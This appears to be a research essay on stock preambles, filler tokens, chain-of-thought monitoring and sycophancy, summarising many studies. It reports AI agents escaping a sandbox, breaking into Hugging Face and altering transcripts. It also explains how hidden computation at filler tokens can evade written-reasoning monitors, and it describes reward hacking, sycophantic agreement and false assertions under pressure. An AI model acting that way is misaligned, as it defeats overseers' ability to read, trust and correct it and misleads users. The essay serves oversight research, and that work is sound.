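| GPT-5.2 | +4.0 | +2.1 | +8.3 | +1.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | +4.2 | +1.1 | −0.7 | −1.2 |
| GPT-4o | −0.1 | −0.8 | −0.7 | −0.8 |

The two Opus models gained about as much from counting as from repetition of the problem, so the extra tokens may account for most of the benefit. GPT-5.2 gained much more from repetition, and Qwen3-235B showed a clear gain only from repetition on the competition problems. Models like these two might benefit from a preamble that restates the question but not from "Certainly!"

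A preamble would restate the question only once, so the question would appear twice in total. For Opus 4.5, two copies raised the competition score from 45.2% to 49.2% and the arithmetic score from 46.2% to 55.1%. Each gain is well over half of the largest gain from repetition on that test.

An earlier study, *Asking Again and Again* (Shaier, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2024), found no reliable benefit from repeating the question. It tested five models on three reading and general-knowledge datasets, with each question stated one, three or five times. The largest gain was six points, for Llama-3.1 answering from memory, and no difference was statistically significant.

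The two sets of results conflict less than they appear to. When Shaier and colleagues supplied a passage, they usually put it before the question and repeated only the question. The question's tokens could already attend to the whole passage, so another copy of the question added little, and the model never processed the passage a second time. Some scores, such as DeepSeek V3's 98% on SQuAD, also had almost no room to rise. With 500 questions per dataset, the study could easily have missed a gain of two or three points.

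A chatbot's restatement is usually a paraphrase, and their results also suggest that a loose paraphrase may be worse than an exact copy. Adding paraphrases written by the model tended to slightly lower the two larger models' scores. On Natural Questions, DeepSeek V3's score fell from 73% to 69% as the number of versions rose to five.

### When the model writes the restatement

The idea of having a model restate a question in its reply predates these experiments. In *Rephrase and Respond*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 to rephrase and expand each question before answering it. Average accuracy on ten tasks rose from 64.95% to 89.77%. On the task of joining the last letters of four names, it rose from 21.36% to 86.82%.

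These gains are too large to come from a second reading alone. The instruction to "expand" the question encouraged the model to add information or begin solving the problem, and nothing stopped it from writing out steps. The rephrasing also removed ambiguities. When asked whether Mother Teresa was born in an "even month", GPT-4 sometimes took this to mean a month with an even number of days. On common-sense questions, where the wording was already clear, the gain was only 1.4 points.

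Restating the question also helps less when a model reasons in writing. In tests by Leviathan and colleagues, repetition produced only five significant gains, with one loss and 22 ties, when prompts asked for step-by-step thinking. They point out that written reasoning often starts by repeating part of the question, and that models trained to reason by reinforcement learning often learn to do this.

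In *Replay Before You Reply* (2026), repeating the question raised Qwen2.5-32B's average accuracy on five tests by 3.09 points when the prompt required a direct answer, but by 0.67 points with default prompts. If the benefit of ten filler tokens shrank in the same proportion, the 0.6 to 3.8 points estimated for Opus 4.5 on competition problems would become about 0.1 to 0.8. This is a rough extrapolation across models and methods, but it suggests that an experiment on ordinary preambles needs to be able to detect an effect of one point or less.

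### The missing experiment

The experiment that would settle most of this takes one model and one set of questions and varies only the text before the answer. It needs four versions of each reply:

- the preamble that the model naturally writes for that question
- no preamble
- dots with the same number of tokens as the natural preamble
- a neutral phrase of the same length, such as "Here is a reply to the message above."

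Comparing the natural preamble with each of the other three versions tests the three changes from the first section's table on ordinary preambles. A fifth version that restates the question would be worth adding, but its results should be kept separate.

The experimenter should run all four versions with reasoning off and again with reasoning on. For the second run, the model can reason once about each question, and the experimenter can insert that reasoning into all four versions. Otherwise, chance differences in the reasoning would hide any effect of the preamble.

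Prefilling is the best way to control the text, so the model should have downloadable weights. Asking the model to write a specified opening is less reliable. When Brauer and colleagues asked Kimi K2.5 to write its own filler, it skipped the dots in 21% of attempts and wrote the wrong number of dots in another 7%. DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 would be good choices, since both seem to gain from ten dots. The prompts should contain no solved examples.

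With an open model, the experimenter could also keep the natural preamble but block its tokens from attending to the question, as Baherwani and colleagues did with filler. A drop in accuracy would be good evidence that the model does hidden computation at the preamble's tokens.

### How many questions it would take

Every version uses the same questions, so the comparison depends on how many answers change from wrong to right or from right to wrong. Let $q$ be the share of questions that change in either direction, and $\delta$ the net difference in accuracy. The number of questions needed is approximately

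$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(q - \delta^2)}{\delta^2}$$

The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance test, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size $\delta$.

For a one-point difference, $\delta = 0.01$. In Greenblatt's test of Opus 4.5, filler changed about one answer in eight, which gives $q = 0.125$ and $n \approx 9{,}800$. The figures for DeepSeek V3 on two facts imply a $q$ of about 0.14 and about 11,000 questions. If a courtesy changed only 5% of answers, about 3,900 questions would be enough. Using different questions for each version would require about 39,000 per version if accuracy were near 50%.

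By the same formula, with $q = 0.125$, the smallest difference a test can reliably detect is about three points with 1,000 questions and more than four points with 500. Most of the studies on filler and repetition used between 500 and 1,500 questions per test, so they would probably have missed a one-point effect.

The full design includes three comparisons with reasoning off and three with it on. Running six tests calls for a stricter threshold, which raises the requirement to about 15,000 questions, or 120,000 replies in all. That is feasible, since Shaier and colleagues already ran 90,000 questions, though they spread them over 180 settings.

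The experimenter could use fewer questions by recording the probability the model gives the correct answer, which can shift even when the model's answer stays the same. But this probability can rise without accuracy improving. In one of Baherwani and colleagues' tests on Qwen3-235B, digits of pi raised the average log probability of the correct answer by 0.33, equivalent to making it about 1.4 times as likely, while accuracy fell from 70.3% to 69.8%.

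Finding suitable questions may be harder than paying for the replies. The questions need answers that software can check, and they must also be the kind that models respond to with an opening courtesy. A program can generate any number of multiplications, but few chatbots begin their reply to one with "Great question!"

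## What this means for monitoring written reasoning

A polite preamble that changes accuracy by a point or less hardly matters to users. The result for dots matters more to people who oversee AI systems. Much of today's oversight depends on reading what models write, and the result means that a model can work on a question while producing text that shows none of that work.

### Why overseers read the chain of thought

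A chain-of-thought monitor is an automated system, often another language model, that reads a model's written reasoning and flags anything suspicious. The developer can then block the response, replace it with a safer action or review it more closely. Korbak and colleagues argue that monitoring catches real problems because models that misbehave often write down what they are doing, as in "Let's hack" or "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to". Training usually rewards only a reasoning model's final output, so it puts little direct pressure on the reasoning to look harmless.

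A recent incident shows how useful such a monitor could be. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running on a cybersecurity test escaped their restricted environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI reported that its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day earlier (quoted in Henry, 2026, *Unread, Not Unreadable*). The monitor wasn't running at the time. The incident also revealed a weakness, since METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that the agents had altered parts of about 7% of the transcripts it checked, though only on a small scale.

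A model may write out its reasoning because it has to, which Korbak and colleagues call necessity, or only because it tends to, which they call propensity. They trust necessity much more. If the most dangerous actions, such as planning a sophisticated cyberattack, require more sequential steps than the model's layers can perform, the model has to write out some of its planning. Propensity is weaker protection because a future model could lose the tendency or override it.

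The argument from necessity has gaps even without filler. It guarantees that some of the reasoning is in the text, but not that the incriminating part is, or that a person could understand it. Korbak and colleagues also say it is an open question whether the most serious harms require difficult reasoning. They don't know how much of monitoring's success so far comes from models needing to reason in writing and how much from their tendency to do so.

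### What filler does to that assumption

Filler leaves the limit on long chains where it was. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, turned this limit into a quantity that one can calculate for a given architecture. As Redwood Research's *an operationalization of opaque serial depth* explains, it is the length of the longest path through the model's computation that avoids every "interpretable bottleneck", which usually means the written text:

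$$D = \max_{\pi \in \mathcal{P}} |\pi|$$

Here $\mathcal{P}$ is the set of paths that never pass through readable text, and $|\pi|$ is the number of steps in path $\pi$. If each layer counts as one step, $D$ is 61 for DeepSeek V3, whether or not a hundred dots precede the answer.

However, overseers in practice often rely on the broader assumption that if a model did something important, its text will show some sign of it. Filler is a counterexample, since DeepSeek's hidden states at the dots contained intermediate results that influenced the answer. Baherwani and colleagues also found that filler helped a model meet a simple second condition that its text did not reveal. They do not claim that filler would help a model evade a monitor in a realistic case of misbehaviour.

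There are good reasons not to be too alarmed. The extra computation is mostly parallel, while the plans that most worry overseers have many steps that build on each other. Baherwani and colleagues note that filler helps much less than written reasoning on the same problems. The tasks were also sums, lookups and short puzzles with one checkable answer, which are very different from deceiving a user or sabotaging code.

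Deliberate training hasn't made the problem much worse so far either. Besides the failed attempts to teach Qwen3-235B to benefit from filler, Baherwani and colleagues tried to train it to work on a second question while writing out its reasoning about a first. The model found shortcuts to the reward and never stored anything useful about the second question in that reasoning. With only one model and a handful of reward schemes tested, this is modest evidence that the skill is hard to learn.

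Stock preambles would be a more serious concern in a different architecture. Some experimental models pass their hidden states directly from one step to the next instead of going through text, so each added token could lengthen the chain of unreadable computation by as many steps as the model has layers. In a 61-layer model of this kind, the ten tokens of "Great question! I'd be happy to help" could add as many as 610 sequential steps, compared with none in a standard transformer. The arguments for treating such preambles as mostly harmless would then no longer apply. Redwood Research has proposed that AI companies disclose how far their architectures allow this kind of hidden reasoning.

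The measure also treats any text it classes as readable as text that people understand. If a model used ordinary phrases as a private code, the code would carry results from one pass to the next, and the real chain of hidden steps could be much longer than $D$.

### How much models can do without writing

Filler may matter less to overseers than models' growing ability to solve problems without any added tokens. As models solve harder problems in their layers alone, fewer tasks require them to write out their reasoning.

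In tests by Baherwani and colleagues that required an immediate answer, GPT-5.2 got 23.2% of the arithmetic problems right without filler, while the later GPT-5.5 got 99.8%. On multiplication, GPT-5.5 scored 98.5%, about three times GPT-5.2's score.

Such a large jump deserves some suspicion. GPT-5.5 can't be prefilled either, but the reported margins of error are about what we'd expect if all 1,000 replies counted, so selection probably doesn't explain the score. But outsiders can't check whether switching reasoning off stopped all hidden reasoning tokens. If it did, a task that looked like a fair test of unwritten reasoning for one model became trivial for another within a few releases.

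Results are weaker when a model has to chain facts from memory. Brauer and colleagues cite a test by Greenblatt in which Gemini 3 Pro answered questions that require three lookups in a row, such as finding a person, then a place linked to that person, then a fact about the place. It got 18% right with no filler and 34% with a count to 300 as filler. Filler nearly doubled the score on a task that looks serial, but the model still got about two-thirds of the questions wrong.

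Newer models seem to continue the trend. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words. He adds that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Neither finding is about filler or preambles.

There are commercial reasons to expect more unwritten reasoning. Baherwani and colleagues point out that short outputs are cheaper to serve and that rivals can't train their own models on reasoning that never appears in the text. A developer might therefore train for unwritten reasoning even if it had no interest in hiding that reasoning from overseers.

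### When the text lags behind the answer

The hidden work described so far happens at meaningless tokens, but a chain of thought made of sensible sentences can also be a poor guide to which answer the model currently favors. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Reasoning Theater*, using two open reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B. They gave the models multiple-choice questions from MMLU, which mostly test recall, and from GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science problems.

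They cut each chain of thought off at many different points and tried to tell, in three ways, which option the model would finally choose:

- A probe, or small classifier, predicted the final choice from the hidden states up to the cut.
- The model itself had to stop there and pick an option.
- A separate language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the text up to the cut and named the option that the reasoning had settled on, or replied "N/A" if it had not settled on one.

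On MMLU, the probe and the forced answers were accurate almost from the start, long before the monitor could find an answer in the text. Boppana and colleagues call such reasoning performative. On a question about the meaning of "New World Order", the probe's confidence in one option was over 90% before DeepSeek-R1 wrote anything. The model then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence did not change.

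To compare the two sets of questions, they measured how fast each method's accuracy rose over the course of the reasoning and took the difference:

$$\big|\,\Delta_{\text{probe}} - \Delta_{\text{monitor}}\,\big|$$

Suppose the probe's accuracy rises steadily from 60% to 95% between the start and the end of the reasoning, and the monitor's from 15% to 95%. The slopes are 0.35 and 0.80, so the difference is 0.45. A difference near zero means the answer becomes easier to predict from the text and from the hidden states at about the same rate.

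| Model and questions | Probe and monitor | Forced answer and monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

The DeepSeek-R1 result is what the argument from necessity predicts. On hard problems the model needs its written steps, so the text keeps up with the hidden states. The contrast is weaker for GPT-OSS, where about half of the difference remains on hard questions. *No Global Plan in Chain-of-Thought* (2026) is consistent with the DeepSeek result. It used trained adapters to predict the model's later text and final answer from its hidden states during reasoning. Across 12 datasets, early states gave some hint of the final answer on simple tasks, but hardly any on tasks with many steps.

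"Performative" makes this sound more deliberate than the evidence warrants. The instructions allowed the monitor to answer "N/A", which stopped it from solving the questions itself but also made it cautious. Part of the gap therefore exists because the model hadn't yet stated its answer, not because it was concealing it. Early confidence can also be wrong. On a question about Python, the probe reached 90% confidence in an option that was correct only for an older version. At step 38, DeepSeek-R1 identified the difference between the versions, and both the text and the probe moved to another option. An overseer who stopped reading once the probe was confident would have missed the correction.

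In 215 of 522 MMLU traces, the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or more throughout. Boppana and colleagues checked whether the model still wrote things like "wait" or "aha" in those traces, since a sudden realisation would be misleading if the answer was already settled. These expressions appeared in 2.0% of steps in the confident traces and 4.5% in the others. They conclude that a change of course in the text usually reflects real uncertainty. They write in the abstract that these changes occur "almost exclusively" where the probe shows large shifts, which is a stronger claim than a ratio of about two to one supports.

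The MMLU result suggests that on an easy question, there is often little computation left for a stock phrase to hide. If the probe can read the answer before the first word, an opening such as "Okay, so the user is asking" comes too late to help find it. On a hard question, the model does most of the work after the opening, in the written steps.

### Reading the hidden states

If the text can lag behind the model's internal state, or reveal none of it, an obvious response is to monitor the internal state too. Brauer and colleagues argue for doing this with filler, because they could recover most of the hidden values from the internal state at dots that meant nothing to a reader.

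Researchers also have tools for less clear-cut cases. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that detect reward hacking as it happens. Reward hacking is when a model gets a high score by cheating instead of doing the task. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) uses a technique that identifies the concepts a model is ready to put into words at a given point, including ones that never reach the output.

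A probe can look only for what its makers trained it to find. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, tried to remove that restriction by translating hidden states into English. One copy of the model, $V$, turns a hidden state $h$ into a description, and another copy, $R$, tries to rebuild the hidden state from the description alone. Training reduces the distance $d$ between the original and the reconstruction:

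$$\min_{V,\,R}\; d\big(h,\; R(V(h))\big)$$

If the description leaves out something important, $R$ can't rebuild it, so $V$ learns to include it. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions showed that the model sometimes interpreted a situation as a test without mentioning it. An overseer would want to know this but can't learn it from the text.

But nothing in the training requires the descriptions to be true. $V$ and $R$ start as copies of the same model, and a misleading description would work as well if $R$ could still rebuild the state from it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the method doesn't explicitly reward faithfulness, and they confirmed their audit findings by other means.

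Finding a suspicious concept in a hidden state doesn't prove that it influenced an action, and a vague intention may be much harder to recover than the numbers and names in the filler tasks. Investigators may also lack access to the model. After the Hugging Face breach, METR's investigators worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts and could not query the main model involved. Henry quotes Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which wrote in December 2025 that most existing techniques "struggle on today's important behaviours", especially when models act on their own over long chains of thought.

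Anthropic has moved its interpretability team towards monitoring hidden states, partly because of worry about unwritten reasoning. Lindsey reports that the company already runs monitors in production based on tools that translate hidden states into text, but that these tools aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. For now they can only supplement a monitor that reads the model's written output.

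### What to do about boilerplate in a trace

Suppose a monitor comes across a stock phrase in a chain of thought. Its presence is almost no evidence of hidden reasoning. By Bayes' rule, if $H$ means that the model did important hidden work and $B$ that the trace contains boilerplate, then

$$\frac{P(H \mid B)}{P(\neg H \mid B)} = \frac{P(B \mid H)}{P(B \mid \neg H)} \cdot \frac{P(H)}{P(\neg H)}$$

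Some reasoning models open nearly every trace with one of the same four words. If boilerplate appears in 99% of traces with hidden work and 98% of those without, finding it multiplies the odds of hidden work by only 1.01, so a monitor that raised an alarm each time would be useless. Long runs of dots or counting in the middle of a real task are more useful warning signs, because models rarely write them unprompted.

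Stripping out boilerplate before the monitor reads the trace would also be a mistake, because opening words can change how long a model reasons and whether it refuses a request. Training can also give a stock word a private function. In one of the training runs by Baherwani and colleagues, the model learned to use words like "wait" to mark which of its own stated answers to keep.

A better approach is to test whether the phrase affects the output. Korbak and colleagues suggest changing parts of a chain of thought and checking whether the final output changes. For a stock phrase, the overseer should test both replacing it with dots of equal length and deleting it, because the model could do any hidden computation over the dots instead.

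Deletion can mislead in the other direction, by suggesting hidden computation where there is none. In another training run, Qwen3-235B learned to write an almost empty passage before it worked on a maths question. Removing the passage cut accuracy from 96.5% to 94.4%. Putting a single random token in its place restored the full score, so accuracy depended on having some text there, whatever it was.

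An overseer with access to the hidden states can keep the phrase but replace its stored keys and values with those from a different question, as Brauer and colleagues did with dots. This is the cleanest of these tests, but only the developer can run it on a closed model.

The overseer also has to decide what to do with the text after the phrase. If it stays the same, any result that the model has already written down will hide the effect of the change. If the model writes it afresh, the answer may change by chance, so one new run proves little. Suppose a model reaches the same answer in 90% of runs with the original phrase and 80% with the replacement. Detecting that difference reliably takes about 200 runs of each version:

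$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.8 \times 0.2)}{0.1^2} \approx 196$$

That is affordable for an audit of a few suspicious traces but not for live monitoring of every conversation.

Even a well-run test of this kind can detect effects only on the output that the overseer compares. A phrase could leave the answer to a maths question unchanged and still affect something else, such as which file an agent opens next. For agents, the comparison should include their actions as well as their final answer.

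## What this means for training out flattering phrases

A developer who wants to get rid of "Great question!" needs to find out whether the answers get worse without it and whether the model becomes less sycophantic. The experiments on filler and opening words are relevant only to the first question. A model can stop complimenting its users and still agree with them when they are wrong, so the second question needs other evidence.

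### What developers have done so far

Anthropic first tried instructions in the system prompt, the standing text that Claude receives before each conversation. In July 2024 the prompt included an instruction to avoid openings such as "Certainly!" and "Of course!", as Tech.co's *Secrets of Claude AI to Be Revealed With System Prompt Release Notes* reported. In 2025 Anthropic went further and instructed Claude Sonnet 4 never to begin by calling a question or idea good, great or fascinating. By October 2025 the prompts Anthropic published for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 no longer included that rule. The company gave no reason, but it may have trained the habit out by then. Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, quotes the prompt for Claude Fable 5.1, which includes instructions to keep replies brief and avoid "genuinely" and "honestly".

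OpenAI had a more serious problem in April 2025, when an update made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's account. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. None of OpenAI's launch tests measured sycophancy. Trial users liked the model, so OpenAI released it even though some expert testers felt it was slightly off. Within days OpenAI changed the system prompt as a stopgap and then restored the earlier version of the model. It promised to add sycophancy tests and to treat bad model behaviour as a reason to block a launch.

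A ban on opening compliments would have done little about that update, which also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

Later in 2025, OpenAI put some of the phrases back. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just made GPT-5 'warmer and friendlier' with a big personality update* reports that the company added "Good question" and "Great start" because users had found GPT-5 too formal, and that it said internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy. This is the closest public evidence to a before-and-after test of the phrases themselves, but OpenAI's claim came without figures, and the company had an interest in the result.

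Wording rules also don't address other kinds of deference. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. It more often followed instructions in system prompts to assert things it knew to be false.

### Praise and agreement have separate directions

If praise and agreement came from one mechanism, training against praise should also weaken agreement. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) looked for each behaviour in models' hidden states to test whether the two share a mechanism.

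In one example from Vennemeyer and colleagues, a user says "I believe 18-12 = 5" and asks for the answer. The model replies "You are brilliant. I think 18-12 = 5." This reply is sycophantic agreement because it repeats the user's wrong answer, and sycophantic praise because it flatters the user. If the user had said 6 and the model had answered 6, that would have been genuine agreement, because 6 is correct. For these tests, the researchers kept only questions that the model answers correctly when nobody states an opinion.

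To find a direction for each behaviour, they averaged the hidden states $h$ over examples that show it ($D^+$) and subtracted the average over examples that don't ($D^-$):

$$w = \frac{1}{|D^+|}\sum_{x \in D^+} h(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D^-|}\sum_{x \in D^-} h(x)$$

The cosine between two such directions is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. In Qwen3-30B, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement are nearly the same in the early layers (0.99) but almost at right angles by layer 25 (0.07). They become somewhat more similar again in later layers. The praise direction's cosine with each of them stays below 0.2 throughout.

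Different directions could still influence the same behaviour, so the researchers also steered the model by adding a multiple of $w$ to its hidden states as it answered. The table gives the average change in the steered behaviour, in percentage points, with the largest change in either of the other two behaviours in brackets.

| Model | Steering sycophantic agreement | Steering genuine agreement | Steering praise |
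|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 16.6 (1.0) | 8.7 (0.4) | 9.3 (0.4) |
| Qwen3-4B | 10.4 (1.5) | 4.1 (0.2) | 3.9 (0.0) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.1 (0.6) | 7.6 (2.2) | 38.8 (7.9) |

The last column matters most here. Steering towards praise makes the model write more compliments, and if those compliments changed its answer, agreement should have shifted too. Agreement hardly changed in the Qwen models. In Llama, the effect on agreement was about a fifth as large as the effect on praise, so the two are less clearly separate there.

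These were easy sums and simple facts, and the model almost never agreed with a false claim before steering. A harder test used questions that invite misconceptions, such as what lies beneath Denver Airport. Qwen3-30B endorsed the user's misinformation in 49.8% of its replies, so the rate could have risen or fallen, but steering praise had no measurable effect on agreement. However, Vennemeyer and colleagues had no natural benchmark for praise, and their main tests increased praise, whereas a developer wants to reduce it.

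Separating the two kinds of agreement can also be harder than the table suggests. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026), steering against sycophancy cut a model's correct agreement with hard facts from 100% to 70% under neutral prompts. The drop was only 3% under the casual, friendly prompts used to derive the steering direction.

### The opinion arrives with the question

In *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) traced how a user's opinion influences a model's answer. They gave three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters multiple-choice science questions, with and without a wrong opinion such as "I believe the answer is (B)". Llama-3.1-8B changed its answer in response to at least one wrong opinion on 32.8% of the questions it reliably got right when no opinion was given. They then studied only the questions where a wrong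 opinion changed the answer.

Their main method copies the hidden state of the last prompt token, at one layer $l$, from the run without an opinion into the run with one. Let $\Delta$ be the model's preference for the right letter over the user's letter. The share of the original preference that the copy restores is

$$\bar{\Delta}(l) = \frac{\Delta_{\text{patched}}(l) - \Delta_{\text{opinion}}}{\Delta_{\text{plain}} - \Delta_{\text{opinion}}}$$

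In Llama, this share begins to rise around layer 12 of 32. To find where the model picks its answer, the researchers ran a control that contained no opinion and swapped the letters of two options. In that control, the share stayed near zero until layer 17. So the opinion is already at the last position, where it can bias the choice, several layers before the model chooses.

In one model, a few attention heads (units in each layer that perform attention in parallel) carry most of the information about the opinion. When Chen and colleagues replaced the output of four heads with what those heads produced in the run without an opinion, the model wrongly agreed on 13.5% of these questions, down from 100%. Switching off a single head entirely raised accuracy by up to 44 points when the prompt included a wrong opinion, and lowered it by at most six points when it included none. In the other two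 models, the information was spread over more heads.

Every prompt in the experiment ended with a prefilled start to the reply, "I believe the answer is (", so the last prompt token was already inside the reply. The experiment therefore doesn't show the model's state before the reply begins. But the prefilled words contained no praise or agreement and were the same with and without the user's opinion, and the model still deferred to the user.

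The answer position can attend directly to the user's message, and deleting a compliment from the reply doesn't prevent this. That is the best reason to think of "Great question!" as a symptom and not a cause. It is probably a symptom of the training. Seven of the ten strongest opinion heads were already among the top ten in Llama's base model, but post-training more than doubled the average effect of the ten strongest. Models also seem to pick up their stock phrases during post-training.

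Even as a symptom of sycophancy, a flattering phrase is unreliable, because a reply can be sycophantic without one. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) includes an example in which a user asks the model, "just between us", whether it really experiences things. The sycophantic reply says "there's something there" but contains no compliment. Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026) describes tests of 11 models, which endorsed users' positions 49% more often than people did. The models rarely wrote that the user was "right" and tended to use neutral, academic language instead.

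That suggests a risk in removing only the phrase. In the same research, more than 2,400 people chatted with sycophantic and non-sycophantic models and judged both objective at the same rate. If users already struggle to notice sycophancy, removing an obvious compliment could make the rest harder to spot.

### Can an agreeing word commit the model?

The argument so far would be weaker if an agreeable opening made the model more likely to agree later in the same reply. No published experiment seems to test this directly by prefilling replies with "Great question!", "You're right" or nothing and then measuring how often the model endorses a false claim.

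The closest is by Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, who studied 22 open models. Armstrong put a yes/no question to the model, forced its answer, and then asked a different question about the same thing, such as "Is chess a sport?" and then "Is chess physically demanding?" If $\ell$ is the log-odds of answering yes to the second question $q_2$, the effect of the first answer is

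$$\kappa = \ell(q_2 \mid \text{Yes}) - \ell(q_2 \mid \text{No})$$

The two conversations differ in only one token, so that token must cause any difference in what follows. Removing a single direction from the hidden states left at most 15% of the effect in the 19 instruction-tuned models, while removing a random direction left at least 75%. One word from a model can evidently affect what it says next. But "Yes" commits the model to an answer, and the effect ran from one turn to the next. "You're right" would be a similar commitment, whereas "Great question!" commits the model to nothing.

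Duszenko (2026), in *Sycophantic Anchors*, tested individual sentences within a single chain of thought. A user with a personal stake in a topic talked with each of four small reasoning models, then suggested a wrong answer to a science question. For each sentence of the reasoning, Duszenko had the model continue 20 times from just before the sentence and 20 times from just after it. A sentence counted as a sycophantic anchor if including it lowered the chance of a correct answer by at least 50 percentage points.

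In the Llama-based model, 87% of the chains that ended in agreement contained such a sentence, most often 5–15% of the way through. In one chain, the model first generated reasoning for the correct answer, earthquakes and volcanoes. It then mentioned that a tsunami had destroyed the village of the user's grandmother, and switched to the user's suggestion of tidal waves.

So wording can commit a model to agreement, but these sentences are mostly about the answer. Of them, 41% were false rationalisations, 22% deferred to the user's suggestion, and only 6% were about being supportive.

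Duszenko also concludes that agreement builds up during reasoning and isn't fixed by the prompt. All of the prompts contained a wrong suggestion, and a probe at the last prompt token correctly predicted whether the model would agree with it only 55–68% of the time, against 73–78% at the anchor. These results don't necessarily contradict Chen and colleagues, because the two studies measured different things. The suggestion could be present in the hidden states every time, with the reasoning determining whether the model agrees with it.

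Stanford reports that telling a model to start with "wait a minute" makes it more critical. The report gives no figures, and the instruction itself may cause some of the effect, but the result fits the finding that opening words can cue a kind of reply. The result also suggests that developers should worry more about "You're absolutely right" than about "Great question!", because the first phrase makes a claim that the rest of the reply has to defend or take back.

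### Most excess praise isn't in a stock phrase

Developers may also want less flattery for its own sake. For that they need a way to tell excessive praise from deserved praise, which *Sycophantic Praise* provides. Its score for a reply is based on

$$X = \max(0,\; P - W)$$

where $P$ is the amount of praise in the reply and $W$ is the amount that the situation warrants. $W$ rises with the quality of the user's contribution and falls with the ability one would expect of that user. "Great work!" is fine for a five-year-old who solves a simple sum but excessive for an engineer. The full method scores praise of the person, the effort and the result separately, with weights fitted to human judgements of 1,000 replies. Given one reply with excess praise and one without, it ranks them correctly about 92% of the time, compared with 70% for GPT-5.4 acting as a judge.

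By this measure, 12.0% of replies from Claude Sonnet 4.6 contained excess praise, as did 15.1% from GPT-5.4, 29.0% from Qwen3-30B and 32.3% from DeepSeek V4 Flash. On moral questions, the rate was 53.9% for GPT-5.4 and 67.7% for DeepSeek. The models most often overpraised insight, for example by calling a shallow argument a "strong, nuanced answer that most people would not arrive at naturally", wording that a filter for stock phrases would miss.

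The amount of praise also barely tracks what users deserve. In GPT-5.4's conversations, the tenth that warranted the most praise warranted about 200 times as much as the tenth that warranted the least, but received only about four times as much (1.87 versus 0.43). Deleting the opening compliment from every reply would reduce the total praise without fixing this mismatch.

### Delete the phrase, replace it or reason first

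The evidence on filler suggests that deleting the phrase lowers accuracy only slightly, probably by less than a point if the model can write out some of its working. Training the phrase out is safer than blocking it in a finished model, which may rely on the usual format.

Replacing a flattering phrase with a neutral one of the same length keeps the token positions, so it should preserve any hidden computation. But the new words could change the rest of the reply, for better or worse, and users would still have to read them.

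A better replacement is to restate what the user said as a question. Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute found that models agree more with users who sound more committed to their position. They suggest telling the model to rephrase the user's input as a question before responding, which they report works better than telling it not to be sycophantic. "I believe 18-12 = 5" would become "What is 18-12?", which removes the claim the model might defer to. Rephrasing also gives the model a second look at the problem, which sometimes raises accuracy.

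If the model reasons first, it has usually determined its answer before it writes the compliment, so deleting the compliment shouldn't make the answer worse. But Duszenko's results show that reasoning doesn't prevent sycophancy, and the kind of reasoning matters. In *SWAY* (2026), a plain instruction against sycophancy helped least when users sounded most certain. Having the model work through a counterfactual first helped more, although Claude Haiku overcorrected on two sets of questions and began to favor answers that disagreed with the user.

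| Option | Likely effect on accuracy | Likely effect on wrongful agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the phrase | Small loss at most, mainly when the model answers at once | Little or none |
| Use a neutral phrase of equal length | Little or none, unless the words steer | Little or none |
| Restate the user's claim as a question | None, or a small gain | Reduction |
| Reason first, then delete the phrase | Gain on hard questions from the reasoning | Depends on the reasoning |

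The last column is inferred, except for the benefit of restating the claim, because nobody has compared these options in one experiment. Deleting the phrases is the obvious choice for a developer who only dislikes the tone. A developer who wants less sycophancy has to train against wrongful agreement itself, and removing compliments from the training data may not be enough. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) found that a model can pick up sycophantic agreement from neutral preference data, depending on which teacher model generated it.

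### What to measure before and after

A developer should run the same tests on the model before and after the change:

- **Accuracy** on questions with checkable answers, with reasoning off and on. Detecting a one-point change takes roughly 10,000 questions.
- **Agreement with false claims**, on questions that both versions answer correctly when asked neutrally. "I think it's B" and "Are you sure?" need separate tests, because Chen and colleagues found that they work through largely different heads.
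- **Agreement with true claims**, to check that the model hasn't just become contrary.
- **Excess praise** in the whole reply, since a model that may not open with a compliment could put one further down.
- **Warmth**, as users judge it, especially when they ask for support.

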